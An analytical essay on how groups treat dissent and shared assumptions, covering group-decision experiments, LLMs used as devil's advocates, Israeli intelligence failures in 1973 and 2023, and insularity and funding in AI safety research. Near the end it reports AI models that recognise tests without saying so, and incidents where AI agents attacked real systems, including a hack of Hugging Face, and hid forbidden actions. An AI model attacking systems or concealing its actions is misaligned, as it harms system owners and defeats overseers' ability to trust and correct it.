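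Nemeth also claims, in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), that dissent stimulates thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. The 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested a version of this claim. Students had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The researchers divided the facts so that most people initially preferred one of the three weaker candidates. They asked each student for a preference, formed groups of three according to the answers, and analysed 135 groups.

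| Before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had read all the facts | 19 | 100% |
| All members preferred the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that began unanimous, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another. A mistaken dissenter did help, raising the share of groups that chose well from 7% to 26%, although this difference is only just statistically significant and most of those groups still chose badly. A dissenter who was right helped much more, but an organisation can't deliberately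 appoint one without already knowing which of its beliefs is false.

Despite these results, assigned dissent may still be useful. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues gave groups a mystery to solve, with the clues divided among the members. In some groups they asked one member to question assumptions and encourage the others to think differently, and these groups did much better than the rest. The researchers did not observe these members at work, so it is unclear how they helped. They may have just led people to share more clues.

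Conflict can also do harm. *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, a meta-analysis of working teams, reports an average correlation with performance of −0.09 for disagreement about the task and −0.28 for personal conflict. Failing teams probably quarrel more, so these figures do not prove that conflict caused the poor performance, but they are evidence against the idea that more disagreement is always better.

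### A language model as the critic

Objecting carries no personal risk for a language model, so it might seem well suited to the role of dissenter. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with 138 online groups of three. Each group had to pick the best of three job candidates, with the relevant information divided among its members. In two-thirds of the groups, the model followed the conversation and could summarise it, prompt quiet members or argue for another option when agreement came too quickly. The model was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with the model and 32.6% of those without.

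This is a large improvement, but the experiment did not test the devil's advocacy separately from the summaries and prompts. Each member's information also pointed to a different candidate, so the groups did not begin with a shared mistake. Groups with the model were much more likely to agree unanimously, and the researchers counted a decision as correct only if it was unanimous. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the model helping members agree.

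Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested an AI critic in groups with unequal power. Each of the 24 groups had three people playing senior staff and one playing a junior who preferred a different option. In one version, the model regularly posted counterarguments it had generated. Juniors liked this and were more satisfied with the discussion and its result. In the other version, juniors could also privately message the model, which rephrased their message and presented it as its own. Juniors then felt less safe and more marginalised than with no model, because they watched the others disregard their opinions. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior participant said.

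In both versions, the final decisions mostly stayed with the majority. The experiment was small and its roles were artificial, but in it the model made objections easier to voice without giving the senior members a reason to act on them.

### The conception of 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Six weeks later the Israeli cabinet set up an inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The Agranat Commission (1974) blamed the surprise mainly on Military Intelligence and its attachment to an assumption that insiders called "the conception". Under this assumption, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to attack deep inside Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

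The commission found that the conception had become obsolete by the time of the war. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that Israeli intelligence had ignored information about Egypt's more limited aims of erasing the humiliation of its 1967 defeat and holding the banks of the canal. Egypt could pursue those aims without first being able to destroy Israel's airfields.

The army's plans also depended on a promise by Eliyahu Zeira, the director of Military Intelligence, to warn commanders of an all-out attack early enough for them to call up the reserves. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Yet the army relied on it so completely that it had no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack.

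Military Intelligence received many warnings in the days before the war. Its analysts explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as defensive. Zeira did not use all the means of gathering information available to him, and on 5 October his staff still considered war unlikely. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* describes declassified testimony that an intelligence officer who predicted a Syrian attack was reprimanded. At about 4.30 on the morning of 6 October, Zeira reported that war would begin at six that evening, but it began at about two in the afternoon.

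Zeira's deputy for research, Arye Shalev, told the commission that he had been willing to reassess the conception from time to time. The commission read his department's papers and concluded that his assessments had never departed from it. Shalev may well have been sincere, which is one reason to assign the task of questioning assumptions to someone else.

The commission recommended that Zeira, Shalev and the chief of staff, David Elazar, leave their posts. It found that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had behaved reasonably in relying on his advisers. JTA's *Behind the Headlines Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment* reported that many Israelis thought this spared the politicians, since Prime Minister Golda Meir and Dayan had believed in the conception too.

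### An office that argues the opposite

The commission was also troubled that only one organisation in Israel assessed intelligence, so ministers and commanders all received the same judgement. On its recommendation, the army created a unit to challenge prevailing assessments, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". American intelligence agencies also tried to institutionalise devil's advocacy in the mid-1970s, as *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes.

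The Israeli unit was permanent and had a famous disaster to justify it, but it also had an image problem. *פרקליט השטן* ("Devil's Advocate"), an article in an Israeli army journal, criticises the official name for the unit's work, "intelligence review", for sounding mechanical. The Hebrew word for review is related to the word for criticism, and the article suggests that people therefore expect something pedantic, formulaic and based on hindsight. By 2023 the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff.

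### Warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, Hamas fighters from Gaza broke through the border fence. They killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 hostages. Hamas had controlled Gaza since 2007, and Israeli leaders assumed that it wanted to govern, was content with modest economic growth and was deterred from risking a major war. They also assumed that it could not mount a large attack.

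*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) collects the warnings that were public by then. The most striking was a Hamas plan for a large-scale assault, which Israeli intelligence had obtained more than a year before the October 2023 attack and called Jericho Wall. Leaders treated Hamas's military preparations as an aspiration or a show. According to Lawfare, another document warned that Hamas intended to take 200 to 250 hostages. Junior officials in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, say they alerted senior officers to this document and were ignored.

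| Date in 2023 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July | A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 reported that Hamas battalions were practising twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli villages. | A lieutenant colonel said it sounded "imaginary". |
| Weeks before the attack | Border sentries reported almost daily drills, drones along the fence and practice attacks on a model tank. | Analysts did not include the reports in their wider assessments. |
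| 21–27 September | The head of the review unit argued in two papers and two meetings that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. | Senior officials ignored the papers. |
| Late September | Egypt's intelligence chief reportedly telephoned the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to warn of a "terrible operation". | Netanyahu was reportedly not very interested. His office denied that the call took place. |
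| Late September or early October | Sergeant "V" of Unit 8200 emailed senior intelligence officers that Jericho Wall was no longer only a plan on paper. | The assessment did not change. |
| Night of 6–7 October | Dozens of Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. | Commanders thought it was probably an exercise and left border security unchanged. |

Shin Bet, the domestic security service, also dismissed a tip from a source in Gaza about the plan and its timing. Its staff did not pass the report up because they expected more intelligence to arrive if the attack was really approaching. The army had made the same mistake in 1973, when it was confident that it would get a later warning.

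The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* quotes, from a television report, a letter the review unit's head wrote in December 2023. He said he had challenged what he called "our fundamental basic assessment", that Hamas wanted quiet. He had argued that Hamas was worried by Israel's progress towards relations with Saudi Arabia and by signs that its rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering. He said the two papers went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. He wrote the letter after the attack and had reason to stress his foresight, but the papers date from before the attack.

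He had apparently done what the Agranat Commission would have wanted, and he seems to have believed his own argument. But his readers knew that his job was to argue against the prevailing view. Like the sincere advocate in Nemeth's experiment, he may have been easier to discount than a colleague from outside the unit would have been.

As reported, his argument was about diplomacy and did not include Jericho Wall or the drills. The analysts in Unit 8200 knew about the preparations but had too little rank to force a review of Hamas's intentions. He could explain why Hamas might attack and the analysts could explain how, so the knowledge was divided much as it is in a hidden profile. Nobody seems to have combined the two in a single paper.

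### What the inquiries have found

The army published the findings of its internal review in February 2025 (Roll, 2025, *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*). Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the inquiry also listed "reassuring" signs from that night and found that senior officers had received only part of the information. Commanders did not tell the troops at the border about the warning signs because they feared Hamas would notice a reaction and realise that Israel had detected its activity.

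Israel Hayom (2026) published a more detailed account. During the night Yaron Finkelman, the general commanding the southern front, reviewed the suspicious and reassuring signs with the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi. He said that everyone he had consulted thought the chance of an attack in the next few hours was almost zero. One of Military Intelligence's investigations found that officers had read the unusual activity as an exercise, or as preparation for an Israeli strike that Hamas expected. Analysts had also explained Egypt's 1973 build-up as an exercise.

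These officers had some grounds for their judgement, because Hamas had activated Israeli SIM cards during earlier exercises without attacking. The same signal was therefore weak evidence of an attack, but it was not evidence of safety, since a real attack would have begun in the same way.

Several questions remain open. A committee of retired officers under Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries and in November 2025 judged some of them inadequate. Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, also appointed a panel of experts to examine why the army had failed to act on its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Israeli Intelligence Flagged*. The same article describes a drone operation in Gaza and notes that the first report and a later one differed on how much the operation had revealed. *The October 7 Attack* (Wyss, 2024) lists other early claims that proved doubtful or false, including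 that Israel had received no warnings.

The military conducted or commissioned all these inquiries. In 1973 the cabinet ordered an independent investigation within weeks, but by September 2024 Netanyahu was still refusing to appoint one. Much of the public evidence comes from leaks, and the leakers may have wanted to blame the army or deflect blame from themselves. There is therefore more evidence about what sergeants and generals did than about what ministers knew.

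### Staff, sources, policy and deception

A shortage of staff explains some of the failure. In 2021 the army reduced the number of people in Unit 8200 who worked on Gaza and stopped covering it at night and at weekends. Hamas attacked early on a Saturday. The unit had also stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios, which officers considered a waste of effort, and the army had closed its unit for monitoring Arabic social media. More staff might have produced a warning in the final hours. But the army made these cuts largely because it thought Hamas was a minor threat, and the cuts then reduced the evidence that could have contradicted that assumption.

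With more staff, the review unit might have had time to study the drills and the attack plan alongside its diplomatic argument. But if its papers were as widely distributed as its head says, the unit's small size does not explain why officials ignored them.

Poor sources are a better explanation for Israel not knowing the date of Hamas's 2023 attack than for its belief that Hamas was deterred. Israel had few human sources in Gaza after it withdrew its settlers in 2005 and Hamas took control two years later, and better ones could have revealed the date. But Israeli intelligence had the attack plan, the sentries' reports and intercepted communications about the rehearsals. In 1973 it had an exceptional source in the Egyptian official Ashraf Marwan, yet according to a report published by the Israel State Archives, the Egyptians were surprised that Israel was not responding to their preparations.

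Political policy is harder to separate from that belief. Stein (2024) argues that accounts of surprise attacks should include leaders' worldviews and the political priorities that follow from them, as well as intelligence staff's errors. Hanauer and Connell write that Netanyahu's government prioritised Iran, Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank, and in effect supported Hamas's rule in Gaza. A policy of buying quiet from Hamas made sense only if Hamas could be satisfied with quiet. Leaders who accepted the warnings would have had to abandon the policy and move troops from the West Bank, where the government's political supporters wanted them.

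This resembles the protection of existing relationships, but the evidence does not show that leaders privately expected an attack and ignored the threat for political reasons. Netanyahu has said that his security chiefs assured him Hamas was deterred. His critics reply that his policy encouraged them to think so, which could also be true. Finkelman and Halevi, at least, had no obvious political motive for leaving their own soldiers unprepared that night, and their behaviour is easier to explain if they too believed Hamas was deterred.

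Deception played a part in both attacks. The Agranat Commission concluded that Egypt had used a supposed exercise to mislead Israel. Hanauer and Connell think that Hamas deceived Israeli intelligence about its intentions. Yet Hamas rehearsed in view of the border sentries, and it did not need to hide the drills as long as Israeli officers considered them harmless. It is much easier to exploit an assumption that the target already holds than to create one. Deception therefore explains why the assumption did so much harm better than it explains why the assumption survived inside Israeli intelligence.

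The junior analysts and sentries wrote their objections bluntly and repeatedly, and several colleagues in Unit 8200 agreed with them. Hanauer and Connell blame a rigid hierarchy that stifled dissent, especially from women, who made up most of the sentries. That is a form of pressure, but it is not groupthink in Janis's sense, because the juniors stated their objections openly and their seniors dismissed them.

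### What a critic needs besides the appointment

The review unit had access to the decision-makers, and its head used it four times in a week, but no one was required to answer him. If the head of Military Intelligence had been required to reply in writing, he would have had to state why he still thought Hamas was deterred and what evidence would change his mind. Large Hamas rehearsals of a captured attack plan would have been an obvious example of such evidence. Bryan O'Connor's formal vote at NASA in 2006 had placed the agency's head under a similar obligation.

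A critic also needs the raw evidence, including reports that more senior analysts have dismissed. If the unit sees only finished assessments, it will know little more than the people it is supposed to challenge. Sergeant V's email might have carried more weight in one of the unit's papers, and V's evidence would have strengthened the unit's argument.

Reviewers assigned to dissent also need the freedom to agree. As the calculation with the manager showed, listeners learn little from an objection that would be raised regardless of the facts. A review unit that examined many assessments, endorsed most of them and kept a record of its objections would give readers some basis for judging when to worry. No public record shows how often Ipcha Mistabra had been right or wrong before 2023. If it had predicted several wars that never came, officials had a better reason for ignoring it than the outcome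 suggests.

The Cipher Brief recommends training all analysts to test competing explanations instead of relying on a few appointed contrarians. This would help when evidence never reaches the contrarians, but analysts can easily neglect a duty they all share. In 2011 the American director of national intelligence abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning on the grounds that all analysts were responsible for warning. Hanauer and Connell write that those analysts receive little or no training in it.

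Even a critic with all these advantages will often fail to persuade people and will sometimes be wrong. Letting the critic demand a precaution may be more useful than requiring everyone to accept the criticism. In 1973, the Israeli army could have prepared a defence that would work without early warning, even if it did not believe Egypt would attack. Commanders who did not expect Hamas to attack on 7 October could still have kept enough troops near Gaza in case they were mistaken. Such precautions cost money and take soldiers from other duties, so a critic could not demand them against every possible danger. Roll found that earlier reviews of Israel's intelligence system had led to only partial reforms, because institutions resisted change and senior politicians lacked the resolve to impose it.

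## AI safety research: shared backgrounds and common funders

AI safety is a loose field of company teams, charities, university groups and independent researchers who study how to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Nobody has the authority to order the field to reassess its assumptions, as Israel's generals could have ordered a fresh assessment of Hamas at any time. If its members share a false belief, the most likely reasons are who joins the field and who funds it.

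It is also harder to tell which of the field's beliefs are false. For NASA and Britain's pandemic planners, events eventually showed which assumptions were wrong. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that nobody can learn from extinction because it can happen only once, and that if it never happens, it will be hard to tell whose work prevented it. Donors therefore judge projects by indirect signs of progress, and the signs they look for depend on what they already believe about the danger.

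### From web forums to a funded field

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the creation of AI more capable than people. By 2005 its staff had realised that such an AI might destroy humanity, and they began working to prevent that. The field therefore exists partly because people reversed their own core assumption. Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning became the central texts of LessWrong, a web forum whose regulars are known as rationalists. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom exchanged ideas with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than a decade before he published *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced many readers to the danger.

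Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort, got its name in 2011 and brought in large donors. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, started a programme on AI risk and had granted $330 million to the field by 2023. The newcomers differed from MIRI in expecting AI to improve gradually, thinking the technical problems less hopeless, and preferring experiments on real systems to theory. But they kept much of MIRI's vocabulary. Campos and Schiff partly blame rationalist culture for the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

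### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied how this culture sustains itself, and published the results in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography, meaning they observed the community's everyday practices. They followed its web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and analysed its research papers. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

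The study identifies four channels through which the community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A computer science student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, follow debates on the forums and take careers advice from an organisation in the same community. She would find similar ideas in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, in papers posted on the forums, and in competitions whose sponsors choose the questions. If the same few hundred people contribute to all four channels, she may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

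Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left out parallel communities, such as researchers in AI ethics, who concentrate on present harms like discrimination. Their study therefore cannot show that AI safety is more uniform than other young fields, which also have favourite textbooks and prizes. It describes how beliefs spread but does not test whether they are true. As a remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes making researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check their claims. This would make criticism easier but would not oblige anyone to answer it.

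### What 17 insiders thought was going wrong

Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) and asked them about the field's mistakes. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, so the answers describe the field as it was about three years ago.

| Complaint | Interviewees who raised it | How they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Too much reliance on certain theoretical arguments | 9 | Evan Hubinger replied that theory had been the best work available before there were capable models to test. |
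| Too insular | 8 | Some wanted closer ties with AI ethics, others with universities or the social sciences. |
| Poor communication with the public | 6 | Four thought some advocates too extreme. David Krueger thought the field too afraid of dramatic language. |
| Too little independent thought | 4 | Alex Turner objected to "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers. |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 | One other interviewee supported a pause. |

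Some of these complaints contradict one another, since the field cannot become both more cautious and more dramatic in its language. McLean found no consensus about the field's mistakes. But the complaints about insularity and independent thought are compatible, because people who rarely meet outsiders have fewer opinions to choose from. The figures for these two complaints are minimums, because McLean did not raise every subject with every interviewee.

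The contradictions are also evidence against simple groupthink, since these people criticised their colleagues on the record and often by name. However, everyone McLean approached already believed to some extent that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews therefore show lively disagreement about how to reduce the danger, but provide little evidence about whether anyone in the field doubts that it exists.

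### Where the money comes from

The foundation Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

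The *AI safety funder bulletin* compares Coefficient Giving with the field's other donors. The bulletin's figures are partly estimates, and its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the foundation's own.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
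| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Six smaller funders together | about $29 million | about $50 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. Squaring each funder's share and adding the results, as Uzzi did for New York's clothing contractors, gives a concentration score of 0.54 for 2025 and 0.38 for 2026. A field with two equal funders would score 0.50, and one with three would score 0.33. There may be fewer independent donors than these scores suggest, because one of the smaller funds gets part of its initial money from Dustin Moskovitz, who also finances Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, who also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

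This concentration makes beliefs about what to fund hard to change. A researcher who disagrees with Coefficient Giving can apply to funders with different views. Tallinn, for example, favours legal limits on AI, such as speed limits and off-switches. But his fund expects to give about 3% as much as Coefficient Giving in 2026.

The foundation has also made it easier for its staff to approve grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so fewer people have to be convinced before the money goes out. In one case the staff approved $10 million for an institute 12 days after the first conversation. They cite rapid progress in AI as a reason for hurrying, and delay would be harmful if they are right. The $10 million went to Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, to draw other leading mathematicians into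 AI safety, so a quick decision by a few people may still bring in researchers from outside the field.

Coefficient Giving has also paid people to examine its own assumptions. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes the team he joined there in 2019 and later led, which investigated the beliefs behind the foundation's priorities. He sums up these hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Few organisations in the earlier cases examined their assumptions so directly. But the investigators worked for the foundation, and concluding that AI was not dangerous would have undermined one of its main programmes.

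### How acquaintances vet one another

Carlsmith's move to Anthropic in November 2025 is one example of how people move between organisations in the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives several more. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also provides most of Transformer's funding. These examples were chosen to illustrate a point and don't show what proportion of the field's staff came through such connections.

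Organisations hire this way partly because the field had no degree courses or established careers in its early years, so employers and donors had to judge applicants without the usual credentials. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a small research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that recruiters have to vet a stranger from the beginning, whereas "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier".

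A recruiter can favour acquaintances this way without preferring them as people. Suppose applicants' ability averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and two applicants both appear to be worth 70. The recruiter has worked with one of them, so her impression of him has a typical error of only 5 points. She knows the other from a short test with a typical error of 10. The best estimate starts from the average and moves towards the impression by the fraction

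ability variance / (ability variance + error variance)

This fraction is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 for the acquaintance and 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5 for the stranger, so the recruiter should estimate their abilities at 66 and 60. If she hires only people she rates at 65 or above, the acquaintance gets the job, and the stranger would have needed to score 80 on the test. The numbers are invented, but they show how a fair recruiter can produce a team of people who already know one another. A longer test or a paid trial for strangers would narrow the gap between the two fractions.

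Some of the field's publishing depends on the same kind of trust. To join the Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, researchers need "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. Many researchers skip journals and conferences because review takes months. When Krueger asked people outside universities why they did not publish in these venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

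Forum discussions are quick and often detailed, but authors can ignore their critics. At a conference, they have to satisfy reviewers they did not choose. However, reviewing in computer science can be poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. The field would gain little if careless reviews replaced careful comments from friends.

### Scheming models and signing apes

In AI research, scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who seemed to be learning to sign in sentences. When Terrace studied recordings of Nim, he concluded that the chimpanzee was largely imitating his teachers.

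Summerfield and his colleagues thought that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory. They warned that research on AI scheming could repeat these mistakes. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they added that "a small set of overlapping authors" wrote most of the papers on rogue behaviour. These authors belonged to a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon, and people worried about a danger may read too much into signs of it.

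This argument is about shared background, because it does not describe anyone hiding doubts. It is a good reason to demand stricter experiments, but an author's motives are not proof that a particular result is wrong. Sigal Samuel reported in Vox that Summerfield and his colleagues wanted more rigour because they took the risks seriously.

One reply to the comparison is that AI models are much easier to study than apes. Researchers can repeat a test thousands of times with one detail changed and can measure what happens inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn this internal activity into text. One copy of a model converts a list of internal numbers into a description, and a second copy estimates the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the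 pair for accurate estimates, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers.

Anthropic used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it, and the researchers supported this finding with other methods. This combined evidence is much stronger than an anecdote about a strange conversation. But training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true, so they still need independent checks.

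The evidence now also includes incidents outside staged tests. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Coefficient Giving mentions an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together over several days to hack the company Hugging Face.

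These incidents make it hard to dismiss concealment as something researchers read into test results. They do not show why a model conceals things. It may have a lasting goal of its own, or it may have learned in training that hiding mistakes earns higher scores. Summerfield's warning about human traits still applies to that question and to the people investigating it. One investigator of the Hugging Face incident was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, for which Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million in funding.

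### The hope of explaining neural networks completely

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network produces its answers by breaking the network into understandable pieces. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that if people could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Completely understanding a model would also help with scheming, because the model could hardly hide a plan from people who could read all its workings.

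Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for this work "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academic specialists in language processing complained that newcomers ignored their conferences and rediscovered their methods. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that academics were joining in anyway because students needed advisers, funders needed grant recipients, and there was free pizza.

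Hendrycks's point about grantmakers is hard to confirm. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which compiles 323 events in the field's history, lists only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability. Yet papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. The grant records are incomplete and leave out company salaries, which probably paid for much of the work. Anthropic's influence is therefore a more plausible explanation for this growth than donors' money.

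Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its approach first. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues announced that they had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks to solving particular safety problems. They had already reported disappointing results for the sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to separate a network's activity into simpler parts. A much simpler technique had detected harmful requests better. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also credited the example of Anthropic's researchers, who had investigated whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested.

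The DeepMind team now measures its progress on practical tasks that stand in for later safety problems. This gives it a routine way to find out when a favourite method does not work, which it largely lacked when it was pursuing complete understanding. Intel's rule for allocating factory capacity provided a similar check on its memory chip business.

Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but that this has proved difficult and it now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. He says the team changed partly because staff need explanations for real incidents of misbehaviour. They are also becoming less able to rely on a model's written reasoning, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. He also cites tools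 that translate internal activity into text, which are now good enough to help monitor models in use but not to serve as the main defence.

The outside critics may have had some influence, but failed tests, urgent needs and a promising alternative seem to have mattered more. The alternative probably made the change easier, as microprocessors did for Intel. Neither team had to give up interpretability or dismiss its staff, and both could keep using most of their skills.

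Even so, these researchers may be giving up on full explanation too early. Much of the effort had rested on another assumption, that individual neurons in a network are too tangled to interpret. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts, and they built tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate those concepts.

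In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and much of the field misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, which he blames on faults in the model's design. With the same size and training data but later design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

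Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. If he is right, shared experience explains the mistake well, because researchers had learned from the same few famous neurons in the same early models. But the people correcting it are also insiders. Cammarata had accepted the old explanation, and Shone and Dunlap published their results as Anthropic researchers.

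### New entrants, open criticism and differing forecasts

The field has more sources of people and money than it had when McLean did his interviews. *A genealogy of AI safety* records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, and large government programmes in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere. It also says that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. This is doubtful, because the grants it lists from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026 come to about $335 million, less than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 alone. Even so, governments have made it possible to work on AI safety without a grant from effective altruists, and Summerfield's criticism came from a government institute.

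Universities long regarded AI safety as fringe, but they now have plenty of students interested in it. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. More applicants make a wider range of backgrounds possible. But MATS also gets much of its money from donors close to effective altruism, and because it admits only a small fraction of applicants, its selectors strongly influence who enters the field.

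Criticism from inside is easy to find, and some of it has led to action. Campos and Schiff describe how Lightcone Infrastructure, a central organisation in the community, closed one of its main programmes because it could not tell whether the programme was doing good or speeding up dangerous AI. MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, MIRI's leaders had treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades. By spring 2026 they had met Senator Bernie Sanders, and one of them had spoken at a street protest. Three of McLean's interviewees had criticised the movement for neglecting the public and government policy.

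The commentator Anton Leicht objects to this change because he fears that a popular movement would drop the risk of extinction in favour of causes that attract bigger crowds. His objection shows why outsiders are hard to include even when insiders want them. People who join because they are worried about jobs or data centres may reasonably want to change the movement's priorities.

Some of the community's expectations about AI also seem to be coming true. The head of AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving writes that people who took seriously the possibility of powerful AI arriving early are "looking increasingly correct", citing rapid technical progress and AI companies' growing revenue. The foundation has spent heavily on that belief, so this is not an independent judgement, but outsiders can check both kinds of evidence.

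People in AI safety with similar backgrounds and funders can evidently still disagree about basic technical questions. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, with some changes, while four expected something quite different.

Recent progress supports what Carlsmith calls "AI soon" and perhaps "AI fast". An expert who foresaw the pace of progress could still be wrong about whether AI will be as bad as the field fears.

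## AI safety groups and their ties to Bankman-Fried, OpenAI and Anthropic

Effective altruists and AI safety groups have formed close ties with a rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, and with two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In each case, some people who knew the partner well objected, and an open break would have meant losing a lot. These relationships are therefore a good test of whether people keep an assumption to protect a relationship. It is easy to document grants, board seats and marriages, but much harder to show that they changed what anyone believed.

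### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

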